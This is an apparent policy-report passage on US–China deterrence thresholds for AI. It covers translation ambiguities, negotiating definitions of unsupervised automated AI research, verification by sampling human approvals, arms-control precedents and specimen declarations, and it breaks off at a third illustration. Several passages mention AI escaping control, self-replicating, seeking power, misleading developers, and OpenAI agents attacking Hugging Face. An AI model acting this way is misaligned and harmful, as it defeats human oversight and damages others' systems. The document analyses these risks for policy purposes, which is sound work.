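The same readout describes these red lines and earlier agreements on Taiwan as "the most important guardrails" of the relationship. Trump used "minimum guardrails" to mean limits on AI. Beijing could agree to "guardrails" but take the word to mean that Washington should stop obstructing Chinese AI.

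### Translating the terms for AI

Some of the main AI terms are ambiguous in Chinese, and not always in the same way as in English.

| English | Usual Chinese | What else the Chinese may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 超级智能 | AI in general, when it translates the White House's new term |
| Artificial general intelligence | 通用人工智能 | General-purpose AI, such as today's chatbots |
| Loss of control | 失控 | Anything from a misbehaving agent to an AI that seeks power |
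| AI safety | 人工智能安全 | AI security, including protection from hackers |

Official Chinese texts have mostly avoided 超级智能 ("superintelligence"), as the accounts of the 2026 summits showed. Russia's state-run Sputnik used the term in its Chinese-language report on the White House's September announcement. The term is also the title of the Chinese edition of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about AI that far exceeds human abilities, so it is now as ambiguous in Chinese as in English.

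Even the date of the next talks differed between versions. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising them "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026". Sputnik's Chinese version gives 11月前, which normally means before November. The difference hardly matters for a meeting, but a rival facing an ultimatum with the same discrepancy could lose a month it thought it had.

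*Anquan* (安全) is a more serious problem because it means both "safety" and "security". In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to show that its priorities had changed, but a literal Chinese translation could stay the same. An AI "*anquan* incident" could be a laboratory accident or an attack by a foreign state, and a government might respond very differently to the two.

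### How Beijing sees dangerous AI

Chinese regulators take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that an official framework in 2024 did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. The 2025 version added that this might happen after a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website mentioned threats to human survival. But guidelines issued in May 2026 listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of ordinary AI agents, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. A joint statement against "loss of control" would have to specify which kind of risk it covered.

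Beijing also regards American AI as a threat in itself. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. In *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, Cowhig (2026) translates a *Global Times* article that relayed three Anthropic researchers' warning that AI could destroy humanity this decade. The same newspaper attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic. These positions are compatible, since the danger can be real even if those warning of it also want to keep their lead.

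It is less clear how much Beijing wants AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI is rising among the Chinese government's priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. If so, Beijing might lose fairly little by giving up the riskiest research, as long as it understood that Washington was not also asking it to give up general-purpose AI.

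CNAS also advises American officials to run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. This is reasonable planning, but if a Chinese analyst translated "AGI" as 通用人工智能, a colleague might conclude that Americans were rehearsing an attack on China's whole AI industry.

### Two threats in translation

Suppose the president announced: "The United States will deter any development of superintelligence that threatens our security." A normal Chinese translation would be 美国将威慑任何威胁美国安全的超级智能研发活动.

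Beijing could read the sentence as a narrow warning not to build an AI far beyond human abilities that might escape and harm Americans. Chinese laboratories could then continue nearly all their work. Beijing could also read it as a threat to force China to abandon any advanced AI that weakened America's position. All three Chinese terms support the broader reading, because *weishe* includes coercion, 超级智能 can now mean AI in general, and *anquan* suggests national security. The president could prevent most of this confusion by leaving out all three words, naming the forbidden act, and promising to leave other research alone.

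A Chinese threat might read "如果美方执意突破人工智能安全底线，中方必将坚决反制，勿谓言之不预." This literally means "If the American side insists on breaking through the bottom line of AI *anquan*, China will resolutely take countermeasures, and nobody should say they were not warned."

Washington could read this sentence as a warning about safety. An American company that let AI systems train their successors without supervision would have fallen below an acceptable minimum, and China might attack its data centre, since China used the final phrase before two wars. Washington could also read the sentence as a warning about security, with Beijing objecting to American hacking or chip controls. The countermeasures might then be economic, because 反制 is also the term in China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions. Better supervision in American laboratories would satisfy only the first demand. Washington could judge from the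 speaker's rank how seriously to take the threat, but not which meaning Beijing intended.

### When both sides understand the words

Threats often fail even when everyone understands them, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these differences in language matter much. Godwin and Miller conclude that China's signals had made clear to Vietnam that an attack was imminent, though not where or when. Vietnam occupied Cambodia anyway, presumably because it cared more about Cambodia than about the punishment. In October 1950 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene in Korea if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. President Truman understood the message but discounted it because he thought the ambassador sympathised with the communists.

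Governments also have reasons to mislead. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) distinguishes reassurance, in which states try to show that their goals are compatible, from coercive bargaining, in which they have reasons to exaggerate. An AI threshold has to both threaten and reassure. A bilingual glossary could establish what *anquan* means in a particular text, but it could not show whether the government using the word was bluffing.

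China may also doubt an American threat because it thinks it cares more about the outcome than the United States does. Godwin and Miller report a common Chinese view that past crises with the United States took place where China had more at stake, on or near its own borders. A crisis over a data centre in China would fit that description, so Beijing might fully understand an American threat against the data centre and still expect Washington to give way.

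Misreading a threat can change how much a government thinks restraint is worth, although conflicting interests probably explain most failures and both governments employ people who read the other's language well. In the earlier calculation, the rival valued restraint at 40 when a threat was aimed only at risky methods, and the threat worked if the rival put its chance of being stopped above 40 percent. If Beijing had the same interests but thought the threat covered its entire AI programme, it would value restraint at −50, and the threat would fail even if Beijing were 99 percent sure that the United States could stop it.

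## Declaring alone or negotiating shared definitions

If the president feared that Beijing would misread her threshold, she could ask the Chinese government to help define it before she announced anything. American and Chinese officials would then argue about the wording before a crisis rather than during one. But the talks would take time and might not produce a definition.

### What each route costs

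The president's staff could write a unilateral declaration in a week. Hendrycks and colleagues see speed as an advantage of MAIM, which they think can stabilise relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations" once states realise that rivals can sabotage their projects. But they also want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones and to admit inspectors, and rivals could hardly do either without negotiating.

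A government can also change its own declaration overnight, which helps when the technology moves quickly but gives the rival less reason to trust a promise that everything below the threshold is safe. A laboratory could plan around a joint definition with more confidence, because neither government could rewrite it alone.

Agreeing on a definition helps mainly after a violation. A government that has signed the definition can dispute the evidence, but it can't easily call the rule arbitrary, and other countries have less reason to condemn the response. Agreement adds little to the threat itself, because Beijing would still ask whether the United States could find a forbidden project and would dare to attack it.

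Deadlock is the main danger of negotiating. A state would find it awkward to enforce a threshold it had offered to discuss, and a rival that gained from delay could keep raising objections for years. The rival would also learn from the drafts which activities the state feared most.

The United States and the Soviet Union combined the two routes. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for many years, but according to FAS's *TTBT*, each separately announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit. Neither threatened to punish a violation, but states could use the same method to create a deterrence threshold if they negotiated a limit together and each declared how it would respond to a violation.

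### Working out one definition

To define fully automated AI research, American and Chinese negotiators would have to choose an activity, an observable feature of it, and a threshold value for that feature. They would also have to agree on how to check the value and how to revise it.

They might define the activity as experiments that AI systems select, design and run to improve the next generation of AI models. American companies would object that the same experiments improve ordinary products, and Chinese officials would object that the definition leaves out supervised research, where American laboratories could use their larger supply of chips to stay ahead. A company could evade the definition by calling its experiments product tests. To prevent this, the text could cover any experiment whose results go into training a new model.

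One possible measure is the share of research decisions that AI systems make without human approval. Negotiators would do better to measure the share of computing power used by unapproved experiments than to count the experiments, because a company could easily get round a count. Suppose a company runs 10,000 experiments in a month. People approve all 9,000 small ones, which use one unit of computing power each, and none of the 1,000 large ones, which use 100 units each. Only 10 percent of the experiments lack approval, but they use 92 percent of the computing power.

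China might still object that a limit on the share of unapproved research doesn't account for the amount. Under a 50 percent limit, a Chinese laboratory that devoted 1,000 chips to research and left 60 percent of the work unapproved would break the rule. An American laboratory that devoted a million chips and left 40 percent unapproved would comply, despite running more than 600 times as much unapproved research.

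The negotiators would also have to define approval. One employee could approve a "programme" of 5,000 experiments with a single signature, so each approval should cover only a limited amount of computing power. The Brookings Institution's *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines meaningful human control over weapons as requiring people to make informed, conscious decisions, and the negotiators could borrow from that definition. Requiring this kind of approval is largely meant to slow companies down, and American companies would complain about the delay.

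### Choosing the number

The negotiators of the 1974 treaty probably chose a limit of 150 kilotons because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviet side could reply, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, learned overnight that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150, and he raised the American offer. Seismic stations abroad could readily have monitored any of the three limits, so ease of verification did not decide the choice.

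AI companies would presumably lobby in the same way. If American laboratories expected to be doing 40 percent of their research without human approval within a year, they would want a limit of at least 50 percent. Chinese negotiators might propose 30 percent, which would restrain the Americans first. The two sides could set the forbidden level at 50 percent over any thirty days and promise not to act against any laboratory below 20 percent.

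The date the limit takes effect also matters. The test ban treaty allowed both countries almost two more years of unrestricted testing, and the United States used the time to test prototype warheads with two to seven times the permitted power. If an AI agreement gave laboratories a year's notice, they would have a strong reason to do as much unsupervised research as possible before the deadline, and some might build a system so capable that the limit no longer mattered.

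### Checking it

Measurements can mislead even when both sides obey the rule. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. But the hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, so a Soviet explosion of the same size produced a stronger signal. In 1965, the formula had given 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska. An error of that proportion would make a legal 150-kiloton test look larger than 560 kilotons.

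The American government later called Soviet violations "likely", although van der Vink and Paine find that the measurements were consistent with full compliance. The treaty provided for an exchange of data that would have helped correct the formula, but only after ratification. The two countries did not exchange the data until 1988.

Foreign observers of an AI laboratory could make a similar mistake if they estimated how automated its research was from the computing power it used while its staff were asleep. They would greatly overestimate the automation at a laboratory whose researchers approved experiments in the evening and ran them overnight. The two governments should therefore compare records from a few ordinary laboratories before the limit takes effect.

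Inspectors could do better by picking experiments at random and asking the people who approved them to explain what they had approved. If inspectors could recognise a sham approval, and 20 percent of approvals were shams, a sample of 20 would miss all of them only about 1 percent of the time. If 5 percent were shams, the same sample would miss all of them 36 percent of the time, and inspectors would need a sample of about 60 to reduce that to 5 percent.

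Both governments would object to inspectors reading their laboratories' most valuable ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine the code on site and report only whether the laboratory complied. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Each side would still have to make sure that the other had not tampered with the AI inspector. Sampling also covers only the experiments that a company records, so inspectors would have to compare the records with the number of chips and the electricity they used, and look for undeclared data centres.

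The test ban negotiators agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, under what officials called the "whoops" clause. An AI agreement would need a similar clause. Otherwise, a laboratory that crossed the threshold by reaching 52 percent because two supervisors were ill could give a rival grounds for sabotage.

### Keeping it up to date

Any number the negotiators choose will become outdated, and limits on computing power will do so particularly fast as algorithms improve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, a training run *m* months after the limit is set will match the performance of an initial run that used 2^(*m*/8) times as much computing power.

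Suppose the two countries forbid training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations.

| Years after the agreement | What a run at the limit is worth, in operations at the original efficiency | Limit needed to keep the rule equally strict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

After three years the limit would have to be less than a twentieth of its original value. The two sides would probably disagree about the figure, because companies keep their best algorithms secret. A government that thought the halving took twelve months would propose a limit of 1.25 × 10²⁶, nearly three times as high. A fixed limit would weaken faster if AI began to automate its own development. If the halving then took only three months, a run at the limit would become sixteen times as powerful in a year.

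A limit on the share of unapproved research lasts longer, but it also weakens. If a laboratory's research becomes ten times as productive, the unapproved 20 percent will achieve twice as much as the whole laboratory did before.

Negotiators could agree to review the definition every six months, but they would also need to decide what happens when a review fails. If the old limit stays in force, a country that benefits from it after it becomes outdated can refuse to change it. If the agreement lapses instead, a country that wants no limit can end the agreement by refusing to renew it. A formula that lowers a computing limit automatically would avoid some of these disputes, though the two sides would have to agree on the rate beforehand.

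### How long shared definitions have taken

In April 2006, American and Chinese scientists who had been meeting for almost twenty years decided to write a joint glossary because they had found that they sometimes meant different things by the same term, even with good interpreters. They settled the text in November 2007, and the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* appeared in 2008 with about 1,000 terms.

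Most of the terms needed only a translation, and according to the National Academies the scientists planned to define only about 100. Some terms had one meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other, so the two teams wrote a common definition. For terms with several meanings within a single language, the glossary gives the different interpretations. The preface advises people who cannot agree on a meaning to learn how the other side uses the term. A government could learn how a rival uses a word like *anquan*, but a threshold needs one meaning that both sides accept.

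The scientists' glossary led to an official one by the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) traces its history. The five governments agreed on the project in 2009 and published the first edition in 2015. Some countries without nuclear weapons were disappointed that it copied many definitions from existing glossaries and left out disarmament terms. An official from one of the five replied that adopting existing definitions reaffirmed earlier work, and that narrowing differences of interpretation was "nuts and bolts" preparation for disarmament.

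The critics had a point about the choice of terms. Only three of the 60 new terms in the second edition, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), concern strategic policy. One of these is "nuclear declaratory policy", which the English text defines as policy related to nuclear forces that a state makes known through public statements and documents. A private warning would therefore not count. The Russian text refers more narrowly to policy on the *use* of nuclear forces, so a public promise to build fewer missiles might count under the English definition but not the Russian one. According to the foreword, the glossary has no legal status, which probably made such differences easier to accept.

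American and Chinese experts have settled for separate definitions of AI terms. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds by June 2026 and three reports on terminology from each side in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. At the February 2025 round in Munich, the two teams proposed 20 AI risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks(Part I)* (2025).

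The American list defines loss of control as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Read literally, this would include an AI office assistant that ignored its instructions for an afternoon. The list has no entry for superintelligence or automated AI research. Knowing what the other side means is still useful, and experts can publish two definitions side by side without either government having to concede.

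Governments find it much harder to agree on definitions that determine which weapons are restricted. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles but not shorter-range ones, and did not define the exact boundary between the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that Washington wanted a definition that would exempt its new defences against shorter-range missiles. Moscow wanted to restrict these defences because it feared they could also stop Russian long-range missiles.

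The talks began in November 1993, and the two countries signed a definition in September 1997. It allowed defences whose interceptors flew at no more than 3 kilometres a second, as long as nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres. The countries agreed on the same testing limits for faster interceptors and banned basing them in space. But the Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems* reports that each country would still judge for itself whether its own faster systems complied, which left the most contentious question partly open. The definition never took effect, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

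AI negotiators would need to work faster, because at the rate OpenAI's agents improved in 2026, a definition that took four years to negotiate could describe research methods that laboratories had already abandoned.

### Red lines proposed by scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have moved faster. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed four red lines besides the rule against unapproved copying and self-improvement. These would rule out AI that seeks undue power, helps people build weapons of mass destruction, carries out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or misleads its developers about its ability to do these things.

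More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and more than 50 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025. They asked governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026. By early December governments did not appear close to one, and Trump and Xi had not defined even their "minimum guardrails".

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, separates forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance, from forbidden behaviours, which developers would have to design out of their systems. To define a red line, policymakers would describe one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then use examples to narrow the grey area between them. According to the article, this would probably be easier for self-replication, which involves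 identifiable actions, than for seeking power, because an AI that asks for more computing power may only need it to finish its task.

These proposals are prohibitions rather than deterrence thresholds. They would apply to everyone, including the governments that agree to them, and they leave open which country would respond to a violation and how. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face may have come close to the Beijing scientists' line on cyberattacks. Nobody had threatened a response, so OpenAI faced no foreign retaliation.

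The burden of proof differs as well. The article calls for developers to show in advance that their systems won't cross the red lines, and it acknowledges that many developers of today's language models probably can't. A national regulator could then withhold permission, but a foreign government has no such power, and if it bombed every laboratory that failed to prove compliance, it would be at war almost at once. A state that turned one of these red lines into a threshold would have to add a response and a standard of evidence, and would usually have to gather the evidence itself.

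### The case against negotiating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject negotiated limits altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that arms control depends on counting and capping things, whereas the same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. According to a note at the end of the paper, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.

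They also expect China to cheat. In their view, American courts would enforce an agreement against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China would gain from any rule that slowed both countries, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips. They would rather Washington deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access, software and talent without seeking anyone's agreement. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

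Their first argument works better against a cap on AI in general than against a rule about how laboratories conduct research. Their own plan also depends on tracking chips, including those already in circulation. If the United States could do that well enough to keep chips out of China, it would already have much of the information needed to check an agreement. They concede that enforcement currently has gaps, citing a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Those gaps would weaken both their plan and an agreement.

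The argument about America's lead is stronger, since a limit on unapproved research would probably restrict American companies first. But denying chips to China does not prevent an accident at an American laboratory. Xiao argues that some AI risks are too large for either country to manage alone. An American president who believed this would be slowing American laboratories partly to keep her own country safe, so China's gain would matter less to her.

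Cheating is a problem for unilateral thresholds too, because a state can't punish a violation it doesn't see. Joint definitions at least offer a chance of inspections. Dodge and Hochberg are right, though, that an agreement would bind law-abiding American companies even if China broke it, whereas a threat addressed only to Beijing would not bind those companies. Hendrycks and colleagues share some of this scepticism, calling a treaty without verification toothless and expecting states to break their promises unless someone threatens force. This is a reason to attach a threat to an agreed definition.

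Sun Chenghao, one of Xiao's colleagues at Tsinghua, accepts that verification problems and a lack of trust make agreements on the most sensitive systems difficult for now. He proposes that the two governments start with less sensitive subjects while participants in unofficial talks work on the definitions. This is sensible for most AI risks, but it leaves automated research for later, and laboratories may automate their research before the governments address it.

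The Soviet record that Dodge and Hochberg cite is mixed. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. But it also ran a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing the treaty banning them, and Western governments understood its scale only when a scientist defected. A data centre is about as visible as the radar, but the process for approving experiments inside it is as easy to hide as work in a germ laboratory. If the two governments could not agree on inspections, they would do better to define a threshold by the number of chips in a building than by who approves the experiments, even though chip numbers are a cruder guide to the danger.

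## What the first declaration might look like

A government could easily declare the first AI threshold the way President Carter declared one for the Persian Gulf, because an event had alarmed it and a speech was due. In January 1980, about a month after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter used his annual address to tell Congress that the United States would regard any outside attempt to control the Gulf as an assault on its vital interests and would repel it by any means necessary, including military force. He had not negotiated any definitions with Moscow.

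### Six forms

| Form | Who can issue it | How binding it is | How a government reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | A president or party leader | Politically, through the leader's reputation | Another speech, or officials who "clarify" the first |
| Doctrine document | The executive, once its departments agree | It guides planners and budgets, but not courts | A new document, often under a new leader |
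| Private letter, later disclosed | A leader | Very little until someone publishes it | Silence |
| Law | A legislature | Legally, on its own government | Another law, or a waiver if the law allows one |
| Joint statement | Two or more governments | Politically, unless they make it a treaty | Either side can withdraw, but the other will object |
| Statement after an incident or sabotage | A leader, ministry or military command | Strongly, if the government has already acted | It can call the case an exception |

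A commitment announced in a speech can outlast the leader who made it if the government spends money to back it. When President Carter pledged in 1980 to defend the Persian Gulf, the United States had few forces nearby, but it set up a military command for the region in 1983, and later presidents kept his commitment.

Doctrine documents are less permanent than they look. President Trump has replaced the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-25* (2024), on AI and national security, with a memorandum of his own, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes. A rival would have to ask whether an American threshold in such a document would survive the next election. China changes leaders less often, so a Chinese document might last longer.

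The first AI threshold made public may not be the first one a government has issued, because outsiders may learn of a private threshold only after it has worked. In June 1964, President Johnson wrote to the Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü, that NATO might not defend Turkey if a Turkish invasion of Cyprus drew in the Soviet Union. Turkey called off the invasion. A Turkish newspaper published the letter in January 1966, and many Turks were furious with the United States.

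Even if a law penalizes a rival's progress automatically, someone still has to say that the rival has crossed the threshold. Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, Pakistan could receive most American aid only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this as the evidence against it mounted, partly because they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. A president who wanted a trade deal with China might be just as slow to certify that a Chinese laboratory had automated its research.

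Two governments can issue a joint statement without agreeing on a threshold. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States and China set out their separate positions on Taiwan and other disputes in one document. They could declare separate AI thresholds the same way, and each would at least have read the other's wording before publication.

The most forceful declaration may come after an attack. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin then announced that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. The strike made this threat credible. But Israel had not declared a clear public threshold beforehand, and research in Iraqi sources suggests that Saddam Hussein responded by putting far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. When Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, it did not publicly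 acknowledge the strike until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. A state that sabotaged an AI project would face the same choice between setting a public precedent and letting its rival save face.

States are probably most likely to declare the first AI threshold in a statement after an incident. Governments have been reluctant to threaten each other over AI in calm conditions. A serious accident would give them a reason to do so and the public's attention, but they would be defining the threshold in a hurry.

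### Where a government could announce it

A meeting between Trump and Xi has the most authority, because both men can commit their governments on the spot. But the two sides might describe a threshold differently afterward, since each has published its own account of past meetings. Officials in the Super Intelligence Dialogue could spend weeks on the wording but could not promise an attack or promise to refrain from one. The dialogue is therefore a good place to draft a threshold that the leaders later announce.

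Talks among the five nuclear powers that wrote the joint glossary would also include Russia, Britain and France. The five powers' officials are used to discussing declaratory policy but know much less about AI laboratories, so the talks would suit a narrow threshold, such as one on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, better than one on automated research.

The United Nations offers the largest audience, and a state can make a threat there on its own, as Netanyahu did. But the UN Charter forbids members to threaten force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack. Any government could object on legal grounds if a president used the General Assembly to threaten missile strikes on data centres. A threat of economic penalties would be easier to defend. The Security Council could make a threshold binding on all states, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto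 its resolutions.

The G20 works by consensus and mostly discusses economics, but it can still state a principle. Its 2022 Bali declaration, which Russia joined, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons inadmissible. Twenty governments are unlikely to agree on anything as precise as a thirty-day limit, let alone on a punishment. The planned Trump–Xi meeting at the Miami summit in mid-December therefore matters more for an AI threshold than the summit's own declaration.

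### Who might go first

The United States is best able to find and disable a foreign AI project, but its own laboratories are also the most likely to cross any threshold it sets. An American threshold might begin as a remark. Obama improvised his warning to Syria, and Trump has threatened an Iranian tunnel complex without saying what activity there would lead to a strike.

China has more reason to fear domination and, because it is behind, would give up less at first by limiting its own laboratories. But it may not feel rushed. Delaney thinks that if the final advance takes months or years, China will probably have time to notice and respond, though a large algorithmic breakthrough could surprise it. China could therefore wait for evidence and begin with a private warning.

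Russia has no leading AI laboratory to restrain, so it would give up almost nothing by declaring a threshold. Its nuclear doctrine already covers "critical" threats to its sovereignty, and Putin could announce in one sentence that a hostile superintelligence would count as such a threat. Russia could plausibly damage a foreign data centre, but its long record of vague nuclear threats would make this one easier to ignore.

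### A European warning

A proposal published in 2026 would have France, Britain and other European states declare thresholds early and keep them deliberately ambiguous. One trigger would be an AI project that substantially automated AI research outside an international framework. Others would be vaguer, such as too little openness about how a country uses its computing power. The response would begin with trade restrictions and could escalate to cyberattacks, sabotage and finally missile strikes on data centres.

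The main argument for declaring a threshold early is that any state that feels sufficiently threatened will eventually announce one, so it should do so while rivals still have time to adapt. Some ambiguity in the declaration would spare European leaders from having to strike automatically. To make the thresholds justifiable, they would first build international agreement that certain AI projects endanger everyone. They would also offer a way to cooperate through a new body that would run most of the world's advanced AI computing at a few monitored sites, which its members could shut down.

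European states do have one advantage. They have no leading laboratory that could overtake the Americans during a pause, so their promise not to exploit another country's restraint would be fairly believable. The author also thinks that a warning addressed to every country would sound less aggressive than an American threat against China.

The worst problem is that nobody could comply, because the new body does not exist and an American company therefore has no approved framework in which to automate its research. A European leader who declared the threshold tomorrow would be demanding that other governments create an institution, which is compellence rather than deterrence. American laboratories may also have already begun to automate a substantial part of their research, in which case the warning would no longer be early. The author expects that France would probably not act on this approach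 until that had happened anyway.

It is also hard to imagine a French president firing missiles at Virginia. The author points out that Ukraine strikes Russian territory without provoking a nuclear response, but Russia had already invaded Ukraine, whereas a French strike would start a war with an ally. European governments depend on the United States for defence and computing services, and Britain draws its nuclear missiles from a stock that the Americans maintain. Threats of trade restrictions are more believable. A declaration that threatened only those might be worth making, though it would frighten American companies much less.

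The author is unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm, and worries that foreign pressure could harden opinion in the countries it is meant to persuade.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced an American task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It must report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that this period began on 15 October, when the Force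 adopted its charter, so the report is due by 12 February 2027.

The Force has so far dealt with American companies rather than foreign governments. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Clayton will help run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. The president's science advisers will assess risks to computer networks and infrastructure, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

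The Force could recommend a deterrence threshold but probably will not produce one by February. Its other two leaders run the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and a threat against China would also require the military and the diplomats. The Force must also reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). A vague principle might survive that process more easily than a precise trigger.

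Even so, the Force has some of what a threshold would require. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies that would look for a forbidden project abroad, and the group has direct access to the president. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, write that the Force's recommendations will reportedly cover how Washington should respond to AI incidents. If those include foreign incidents, that part of the report could become the basis of a threat. The president could also learn from the reporting system whether American laboratories were about to cross the same threshold, provided companies had to report how far they had automated their research.

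### Rehearsing an intervention, or riding it out

Before threatening to stop a Chinese project, an American government should know when it would be willing to act. The scenario exercise that CNAS recommended in August could help it find out. CNAS divides the path to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close, one has it, and both have it. An exercise on stopping China would fit the second phase, with China as the country that is close. But CNAS warns that the phases may blur together, and if they do, a threshold that depends on telling them apart would be useless.

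Jacob Stokes of CNAS has also urged American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. Doing this early would supply the evidence standard that most draft thresholds lack. If officials found that they could never get the evidence, they might decide not to declare a threshold.

RAND already runs exercises in which participants play the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its normal procedures. A threshold that officials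 wrote during a crisis could therefore depend on whose definition of AGI prevailed in one meeting.

Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, would avoid threatening AI development. Under their "rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter new weapons that rivals develop with AI, and keep its later options open, without trying to win the race or slow it. A president who adopted this strategy could still declare a threshold, but the trigger would be an attack that used AI, and she could promise to leave foreign research alone. Rivals would find that promise easier to believe than one from a government preparing to bomb laboratories, and an attack is easier to recognise than automated research. However, the strategy would fail badly if AI gave one country an advantage that resilience could not offset. It also gives other governments no way to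 stop a reckless project before it escapes control.

### Three specimen declarations

These texts are illustrations. No government has issued or proposed them.

Illustration A: explicit and public, from an American president.

> No laboratory anywhere, including our own, may let AI systems design and train their successors on more than thirty days a year without a person approving the experiments (trigger). The United States will stop any laboratory that does, by law if it is at home and by disabling its computers if it is abroad (response). We will not attack or sabotage a laboratory that stays within this limit (assurance).

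Because the days are counted over a year, a laboratory cannot restart the count with a single approval, but it could still approve experiments without reading them. Congress would also have to pass the law that the president promises to enforce at home, and the text does not specify how much evidence she would need before acting abroad.

Illustration B: ambiguous and public, from a French president.

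> AI research that escapes human supervision, in any country, could threaten France's vital interests (trigger). France would respond in stages, beginning with economic measures and ruling nothing out (response). It will take no action against a country that opens its largest AI laboratories to outside inspectors (assurance).

Some listeners would take "vital interests" as a nuclear hint, because French presidents deliberately leave the phrase undefined when they discuss nuclear weapons. The trigger and the response are both vague, the combination Tertrais advises against. The assurance is clearer and, unlike the European proposal, does not require a new world body. But a laboratory that wanted to protect its secrets would read the assurance as a demand for inspections.

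Illustration C: joint, from the United States and China.

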